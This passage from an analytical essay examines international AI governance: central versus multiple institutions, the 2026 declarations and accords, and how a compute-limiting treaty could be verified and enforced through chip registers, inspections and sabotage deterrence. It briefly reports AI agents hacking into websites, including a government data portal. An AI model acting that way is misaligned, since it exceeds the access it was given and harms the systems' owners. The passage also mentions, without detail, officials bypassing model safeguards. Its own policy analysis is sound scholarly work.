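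Critics doubt that division explains so much. India was divided for long periods without industrialising, and Chinese inventors developed movable type and gunpowder weapons under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of China's people. The Song also faced strong rival states to the north, however, so the example can support either view. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England moved ahead largely because of accessible coal and the resources of the Americas. Division also brought wars, and the Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people.

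Industrialisation began only once, so nobody can separate the effect of political division from the effects of coal, colonies or luck. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people and ideas rejected in one place survived in another. This required borders they could cross and rulers who did not all agree, but not war between those rulers.

### Experiments that others can copy

Many governments can try many policies and copy whatever works. But the state that runs a trial pays for it, while others can copy the result for free. Suppose a trial costs 3 and has an even chance of producing a policy worth 4 to each state that adopts it. A single state's expected benefit is 2, which is less than the cost, so it does not run the trial, although the expected benefit to ten states together would be 20. If the policy were worth 8 to each state, any of them would run the trial if no other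 would, but each would rather wait for another to do it.

Koleman Strumpf argued in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) that this free-riding problem can reduce innovation when power is divided among local governments. A central government counts the benefit to everyone, so it may run trials that no local government would pay for. Local governments have an advantage when their circumstances differ a lot, because each learns less from the others' trials and so has more reason to run its own.

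*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, 2015) argues that districts free to choose what they test also run experiments that are less useful to others than they could be. In the paper's model, a district that tests a policy its neighbours could use gives them a reason to wait for the results instead of experimenting themselves. To discourage this, it picks a policy that suits only itself. The paper's solution is to let districts experiment first and have the centre impose one policy on all of them later. Districts then compete to have their policy chosen, which encourages them to experiment and to test policies that others could accept. However, imposing one policy ends the variety, which is a problem if that policy later fails.

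A centralised state can experiment too. China tested market reforms in a few coastal zones from 1980 before extending them. But Shaoda Wang and David Yang, in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), examined more than 600 policy trials and found that over 80 per cent took place in areas richer than average. Local officials who hoped for promotion also put extra effort into the trials, an effort that others did not match when the policies became national. The trials therefore made policies look better than they were. Officials had misled the central government about harvests in the 1950s for similar reasons.

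States can reduce free-riding without accepting a common government. In 2020 the World Health Organization coordinated a trial of possible Covid-19 treatments on more than 11,000 patients in 30 countries, and found that several widely used drugs did little or nothing. Some states will also fund experiments on their own when they have enough to gain. That same year, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and doctors around the world began using it within weeks. Under-investment in research is a good reason to share its cost and publish the results, but it does not by itself justify giving anyone the power to impose a policy.

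### Matching the rule to the mistake

Decentralised governance works best when a mistake mostly harms the state that makes it, shows its effects quickly and is easy to undo. Tax systems and school curricula mostly meet these conditions. A failure sets one country back a few years, and the others can avoid repeating it. The greater danger in these areas is overlooking a good policy, which is less likely when many governments decide independently.

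Joint consent is better for acts that harm people in other countries and cannot be reversed, such as releasing an organism engineered to spread its genes through a wild population. Publishing a powerful AI model may be another such act. No one can use a failure to do better next time, and each additional actor who can go ahead alone makes a failure more likely.

But requiring joint consent is a bad rule when delay does irreversible harm. If a new disease is spreading, a unanimous decision to contain it may come too late. A single body with emergency powers would act sooner, and a short time limit on those powers would restrict the damage if its decision was wrong.

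Requiring consent also does not guarantee that states will wait for it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries able to alter the climate, four of which promise to respect a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to act whatever the result. The other four could exclude it from the vote, but that would not stop it from acting. Avoiding mistakes with dangerous and irreversible acts therefore requires some way to enforce the decision against a state that disagrees, even if many states share in making it.

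## One institution or several for international AI rules

If a company publishes an AI model that helps people break into computers or design a virus, nobody can recall the copies. States have good reason to decide such cases together, and they need an institution to do so. Cihon and colleagues studied the record of older institutions to ask whether one central body would do this better than several smaller ones.

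### Lessons from trade, climate and landmines

The World Trade Organization is their main example of what a central body can achieve. Its members must normally give one another the best trading terms they give anyone. Its influence extends beyond trade to environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking WTO rules. The UN Environment Programme has no such influence, and overlapping environmental treaties do not have to defer to it. But trade restrictions helped make the Montreal Protocol work, so the WTO may also have discouraged negotiators of later treaties from using an effective measure.

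A single body should also cost less to run and to take part in. Many of the hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings, reports and secretariats, and poor countries cannot send delegates to every meeting. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

However, large negotiations are slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. The Uruguay Round also covered services and patents, so its larger membership was not the only cause of delay. Still, AI talks of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun in May 2019, when one of the most advanced language models, OpenAI's GPT-2, struggled to stay coherent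 for a page.

A central body can also be vulnerable to capture, because lobbyists need to influence only one institution. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. However, decentralisation does not prevent capture either, since having many forums favours whoever can afford to attend them all. Old institutions are also hard to change, as the International Labour Organization's attempt to reform its rule-making in the 1990s showed. A failed AI body might discredit better proposals, or survive and block them.

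Rules that every country will accept tend to be weak, because strict rules keep some countries out. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement omitted most binding duties so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI involved a similar compromise. The United States signed it, but each party may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies. Several narrow agreements could avoid this problem if each great power joined the ones it could accept.

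Having several institutions also lets states move an issue to whichever one suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. Rich countries resisted a UN trade body's attempts to deal with intellectual property and pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then into the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks under a UN weapons convention stalled. They helped get a ban negotiated elsewhere, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that governments recently extended the slow UN talks on those weapons until 2028.

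Separate bodies can coordinate without a central authority and may eventually merge, as separate trade agreements did in the WTO, though that took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that a bad one that states could not get rid of might be worse. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled the gaps between them. They also warned that the real problem might be conflict between the great powers, which a new organisation would not remove. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are powerful central institutions, but they had American support.

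### The power of companies

One of the three, Matthijs Maas, returned to the subject in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Chesterman explains in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that Maas rejects the search for a single blueprint and regards overlapping institutions as a way to experiment and learn. Maas also doubts that states can ban particular AI techniques, because the same technique usually has harmless uses. He prefers rules about what a system can do.

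Chesterman's main complaint is about the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in Maas's book. Maas explains why "we" need global governance, but not why the people with the power to create it would do so. Private companies decide which frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to build, how fast to build them, what safeguards to use and when to release them. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

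This is an important correction to the 2020 paper, which mostly discussed companies as a source of expertise and as participants that could choose their forum. But governments can still overrule companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. The company thought the order was unjustified but took the models offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The US government also restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers need. Chesterman notes that such power can disappear with a change of government. The Biden administration adopted controls on the export of some models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce them.

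Only the governments of a few countries have this power over frontier developers. At a UN summit in November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that an AI company should pay if its software hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed an off switch as a condition of purchase. A country with fewer than 300,000 people has little chance of getting such terms alone.

### What existed by December 2026

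The United Nations has two new bodies for AI. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on its scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses research but cannot inspect companies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting in July had never taken part in an AI debate.

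On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also propose that UN members explore an international institution to set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach dangerous levels of capability, but they do not propose giving it the power to punish. By November, 32 states had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

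President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and online. Signatories of the resulting Paris Call promised a common framework for testing models and faster warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders test their models and to build in ways of stopping those models, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

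dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* names the first six states to sign the Paris Call as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had been among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call. The two declarations therefore partly represent the same group of governments making similar promises twice.

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Many need this help. According to Gill, low-income countries have six teams for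 responding to computer incidents, while high-income countries have 500. Guterres has proposed a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration named no donors.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains why this could matter. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. If American agents entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But the published statements do not define an incident or name the officials who would receive the reports.

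Two other arrangements deal directly with companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. They cannot be sued for breaking the accord, which The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation.

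The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, the maximum rises to 7 per cent or €35 million. The EU has postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 or August 2028. The power to fine makers of general-purpose models is too new to judge by its results.

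| Arrangement | Members | Rules | Monitoring | Judging | Enforcement | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN states | None | Panel reviews research | None | None | American support for the panel |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 32 states and the European Commission | Proposes common standards | Proposes independent tests | None | None | US and China, at least among the first signatories |
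| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Voluntary promises | Outside tests, with some results public | None | None | China at the meeting; the US among the first signatories |
| Bridgetown summit | No formal membership | Proposes a non-binding framework | Proposes independent oversight | None | None | Known American or Chinese commitments |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two states | None | Incident alerts | Each state for itself | None | All other states |
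| White House Accord | US government and six companies | Voluntary promises | Internal controls and outside auditors | No court or tribunal | None in law | Chinese and European developers |
| EU AI Act | 27 states; covers foreign companies selling there | Binding | Commission can demand documents and test models | Commission, with appeal to the EU court | Fines; orders to withdraw models | Military systems; most models kept off the EU market |

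### The Security Council and the pace of development

Unlike these arrangements, the Security Council could in principle order every state to shut down a dangerous AI project. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto an order against their own companies. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Council about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported.

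Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, eleven days earlier. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise requires a company to slow down alone.

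The reason is much the same as in the shared fishery. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, and one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. Evaluators could make coordination easier by detecting sooner whether a rival had broken an agreement. But nearly every leading developer would have to join, including Chinese companies, and The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia wanted to press ahead. Competitors that agree to delay their products may also need their governments' permission under competition law.

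### American and Chinese objections

The American government objects to international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that progress depends on free citizens and sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management. A year later, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

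Cihon and colleagues' evidence gives the United States some reason to fear a slow and brittle institution. But it does not support the claim that national control is enough, because an American model can harm people in other countries who have no say over it. The order against Anthropic also shows that the US government is willing to restrict AI when it makes the decision itself.

China says it objects to exclusion. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. China wants the UN to be the main forum, with every country taking part equally and keeping its sovereignty. In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Its complaint has some basis, since Macron said in June 2026 that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian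 regimes. But respect for sovereignty would also give China a reason to refuse inspectors, and a large UN forum without inspectors would require it to give up very little.

The United States rejects a UN regulator and China rejects a club of democracies, which leaves few options for a single strong institution. The direct channel between them is acceptable to both because neither gives up any authority. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Agence France-Presse that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

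### A working system or a set of promises

The arrangements of 2026 do fairly well on Cihon and colleagues' tests of conflict and coordination. The declarations rarely contradict one another, though contradiction is easy to avoid when the texts are not binding. Most call for independent tests and reports of serious incidents. The Paris signatories plan to use an existing network of government bodies that evaluate AI, and Gill presented Bridgetown as building on the earlier calls.

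Voluntary arrangements do much worse at filling gaps. Several plans now exist for sharing information about incidents, but an international duty to report would matter most when a company or government wanted to hide one. None of these arrangements has a judge who could rule that a member broke its promise, or a penalty for breaking it. The villages Ostrom studied also had many centres of decision, but they had guards and fines to enforce their rules.

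Weak promises can develop into stronger law. Chesterman points out that human rights agreements began with wide participation and shallow obligations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it came into force only in 1976, 28 years later. Such a long delay is acceptable only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

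The existing bodies could become a working polycentric system for testing and incident reports without merging. They would need common definitions and a shared reporting form, and a single technical secretariat could reduce duplicated work. Enforcement still depends on the EU's fines and on whatever the United States and China choose to impose on their own companies.

Macron has suggested making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles, dpa-AFX reports. That would enforce a promise through outcasting, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions do. The EU could probably apply this condition to most companies, because its market is large and the AI Act already lets it order models off sale. But the United States might retaliate with tariffs, and losing foreign customers would do little to deter a company or an army from building a dangerous model for use at home.

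## Detecting and punishing breaches of an AI agreement

An army that builds a dangerous AI model for its own use never has to sell it, so other states would have to stop the project during training. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until it performs well. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

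The strictest detailed plan for limiting training is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. They fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations (FLOP), a twentieth of GPT-4's total, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The number of operations is a crude measure of danger, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

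### Why chips are the main point of control

Training on this scale requires specialised chips. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 as their unit and assume that it performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of days that N chips need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is

10²⁴ / (N × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 11,700 / N

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years. A thousand would take 12 days, and 10,000 would take 28 hours. The treaty therefore requires states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

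Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have at most three manufacturers, while each nuclear item under export control has between 6 and 59. Controls on the most advanced AI chips would also affect few other products, because these chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

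Many chips are already unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which is also building its own chip industry. Anyone who gathered 100,000 H100s in one place could finish a banned training run in under three hours.

### Following a suspected breach

If a government signs the treaty and then secretly trains a model on 1,000 chips in a converted factory, the other members have 12 days to catch it.

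Inspectors could start with a chip register. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest owners of data centres, would be enough to set one up. Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If 1 per cent of the registered chips had left their declared sites, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however long the register was. This check would miss smuggled chips that were never registered.

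Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also help to verify its location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through fibre-optic cable, so a reply within two milliseconds of sending the message shows that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A slower reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. Current chips do not have this feature, and Scher and colleagues doubt that adding it through a software update would stop a determined state. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop hardware that could.

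Satellites and electricity records are best at detecting large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines that supply this power are visible in satellite images. The factory's 1,000 chips need only 0.7 megawatts, which would be hard to notice. Someone could hide a bigger cluster in a plant that already used a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter.

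The government also has to trust its own staff. If 200 people know about the project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87 per cent. With ten people it is under 10 per cent. The treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, but a repressive state could pick loyal staff and threaten their relatives, so even 1 per cent may be an overestimate.

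The table gives Scher and colleagues' ratings of how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors. These ratings are estimates and are not based on field tests.

| | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Some use | Little use | Little use |
| Electricity use | Very useful | Little use | Little use | Little use |
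| Physical inspection | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Time to finish a banned run | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Target for registering clusters of this size | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |

Each target falls at about the time a hidden cluster could finish a banned run, which leaves almost no margin for delay. The treaty's text is even more ambitious, giving states 120 days to register every cluster, including the small ones that Scher and colleagues expect to take two years.

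If a technician reports the factory, another member can complain to the government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining member can also go straight to the treaty's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, and request a challenge inspection. If both countries agree, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. That is soon enough to catch a 12-day run if the tip comes early. But a run on 10,000 chips takes only 28 hours, and the notice period alone would use up most of that time.

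Once a training run is over, the government can copy the model's weights onto a few drives and hide them. Inspectors who arrive later might still prove the breach, but they could not undo it.

The treaty lets owners of registered data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors there have to check that the owners aren't also doing large training runs. Training usually moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require connections between chips that are too slow for large training runs to be practical. They could also repeat a sample of the work the owner declared and check that the results match.

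### Ways around a limit on computing power

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, after four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in nine days instead of two years. A single advance can also bring a large reduction. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

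The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list, and nobody could work on much more efficient training methods or on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them. But a few people looking for a new method on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

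A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could finish a banned run in a week, or in 73 days if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their capacity. This would break the treaty, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but each site would look small enough to be legal. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By a common rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the treaty's threshold for approval but well below the level it bans.

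Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to stop organised criminals or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Developers also release many models' weights for anyone to download, including many of the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. One of these is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes. The largest cluster that needs no registration, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could run DeepSeek-V3, which the treaty would forbid anyone to train.

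Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much research towards superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. Models have become much more capable since then, so inspectors enforcing an agreement signed now would probably also have to check what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that this is harder and might become impossible.

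### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and time to respond.

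Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added a demand for swift and certain penalties for violators, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never adopted.

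The veto was only one cause of the Baruch Plan's failure. Stalin was already building a bomb, which he tested in 1949, and foreign inspectors would have exposed the project. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in the new authority. Acheson thought the plan's penalty clause made Soviet agreement less likely without adding any real power. If a great power seized the authority's plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule.

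### Inspection by the IAEA, and punishment by others

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much less power than Baruch wanted. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. The agency now has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and about 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. If it finds a breach, its 35-state Board of Governors can report the violator to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove can still protect it.

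North Korea's case shows that punishment can come long after detection. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from its nuclear centre and concluded that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it admitted. American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. When North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but broke down in 2002. The Council first imposed sanctions on the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea's first bomb test.

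China's reluctance to punish North Korea, its neighbour, explains part of the delay. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in return. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Iran faced a stronger response. An exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and Russia and China voted for sanctions that December. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for bombs.

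On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day and the United States joined the bombing nine days later, both without the Security Council's permission. Iran then restricted inspections, and at the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. By September, Russia and China were blocking the panel that would have monitored the restored UN sanctions.

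In both countries, inspectors or informants found the breach years before anyone could have built a bomb. Under an AI agreement, the warning time might be only days. The Iranian deal also worked for a time because Iran benefited from complying, and it lost much of that benefit when the United States withdrew. Bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants but made it harder to keep track of the uranium. A strike on a data centre would have a similar weakness, since it would not destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

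### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft borrows much of its language from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties but concentrates power in fewer hands.

| Articles | What they do | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | Ban superintelligence and define the terms | Each state applies the ban at home |
| III | Create an Executive Council and a technical body | The United States and China, each with a veto |
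| IV | Limit training runs | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve medium-sized runs |
| V–VII | Register chips, watch chip factories and check how owners use chips | The technical body coordinates monitoring |
| VIII–IX | Restrict research and track researchers | The technical body sets the limits; national agencies punish |
| X | Protect whistleblowers and allow up to 20 challenge inspections per state a year | The Council must agree on each inspection |
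| XI | Settle disputes and allow sanctions or loss of chips | The Council |
| XII | Allow sabotage or military attack as a last resort | Any member, with review by the Council afterwards |
| XIII–XIV | Test models and amend the treaty | The technical body tests; the Council amends |
| XV | Let states leave after 12 months' notice if they give up their large clusters | Council members supervise |

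This system would be stronger than the nuclear one against a small state. Britain, France and Russia could not veto a penalty unless they joined the Council, and a state could not leave with its equipment as North Korea did. The system would work much less well against the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because the Council acts by consensus and each could block an inspection or a penalty aimed at itself.

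Article XII gets around that veto by letting a member with credible evidence sabotage or bomb another state's AI project without a vote. The other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power that lost a data centre might not keep that promise. Enforcement against the strongest states ultimately depends on the same threat of war that Acheson saw behind the Baruch Plan.

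### Chips as a reward

Belfield's proposal, which he wrote in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, would use trade restrictions to enforce AI safety standards. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether countries applied them to their developers. Under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", members that make advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries that the agency found met the standards. A country that lost access could buy again once it complied.

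Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips is a form of outcasting, and it is more likely to work than most sanctions because so few states have to cooperate. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying them. A cut in supply would therefore hurt a country that planned to train the largest models of 2030. But the country would keep the chips it already had, so the cut would not stop a training run on 10,000 old chips that was about to finish.

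The penalty also has little force against the two leading AI powers. The United States designs most of the chips, and it has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022. Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China to be more likely than one that includes it. He admits that others may resent a system that allows chips to some countries and denies them to others, as many resent the nuclear treaty, but he argues that his plan would at least give China a way to regain access.

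Belfield considers the existing export controls mostly successful. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written mainly by Chinese researchers, says that such controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. Both may be right, since a country with too few chips to match the most advanced American models can still train dangerous ones. Governments can also use the controls for other purposes. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. A chip-exporting state in an AI agreement could similarly trade away a penalty that other members were counting on.

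### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system with no common institution, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that might let one state dominate the others. A state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects such attacks, none will start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives that states already have, not calling for attacks.

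This design avoids the veto by letting every state judge for itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) accepts that such a standoff may arise by default, but argues that it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, which would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat and make any crisis much more dangerous.

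False alarms could be an even bigger problem. Suppose a government thinks losing the AI race would be ten times as bad as the war an attack would start, and that an attack would certainly stop the rival. It then has a reason to attack whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the rival is close to winning. If it attacked at just above that level of suspicion, nearly nine in ten of its attacks would hit a state that was not close to winning.

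The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the risk of letting the state that punishes a breach also judge whether one has occurred. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, partly because it believed there was such a programme, and found none. The inspectors did not prevent the war, but they gave other governments a reason to doubt the American case, and a system of mutual sabotage would have no independent inspectors to do the same.

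### The American order of June 2026

The quickest enforcement against a frontier model so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and led the company to take the models offline. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

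The Commerce Department did not need to persuade a foreign government, because Anthropic and its staff were subject to American law. Hamilton wanted Congress to have this kind of power over citizens. But the same department set the rule, judged the case and imposed the penalty. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that officials had described only one limited bypass. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Without published evidence or an independent ruling, outsiders could not tell who was right.

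The US government had also been in a dispute with Anthropic that year. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had decided to put it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Nothing in these reports shows that the June order was punishment for that refusal, and LBC notes that the dispute was easing. But a government could use the same power to punish a developer for refusing it something else, and this would be hard to detect if the government kept its reasons secret. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

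### What else these powers could be used for

| Design | Who judges | Who punishes | Central authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
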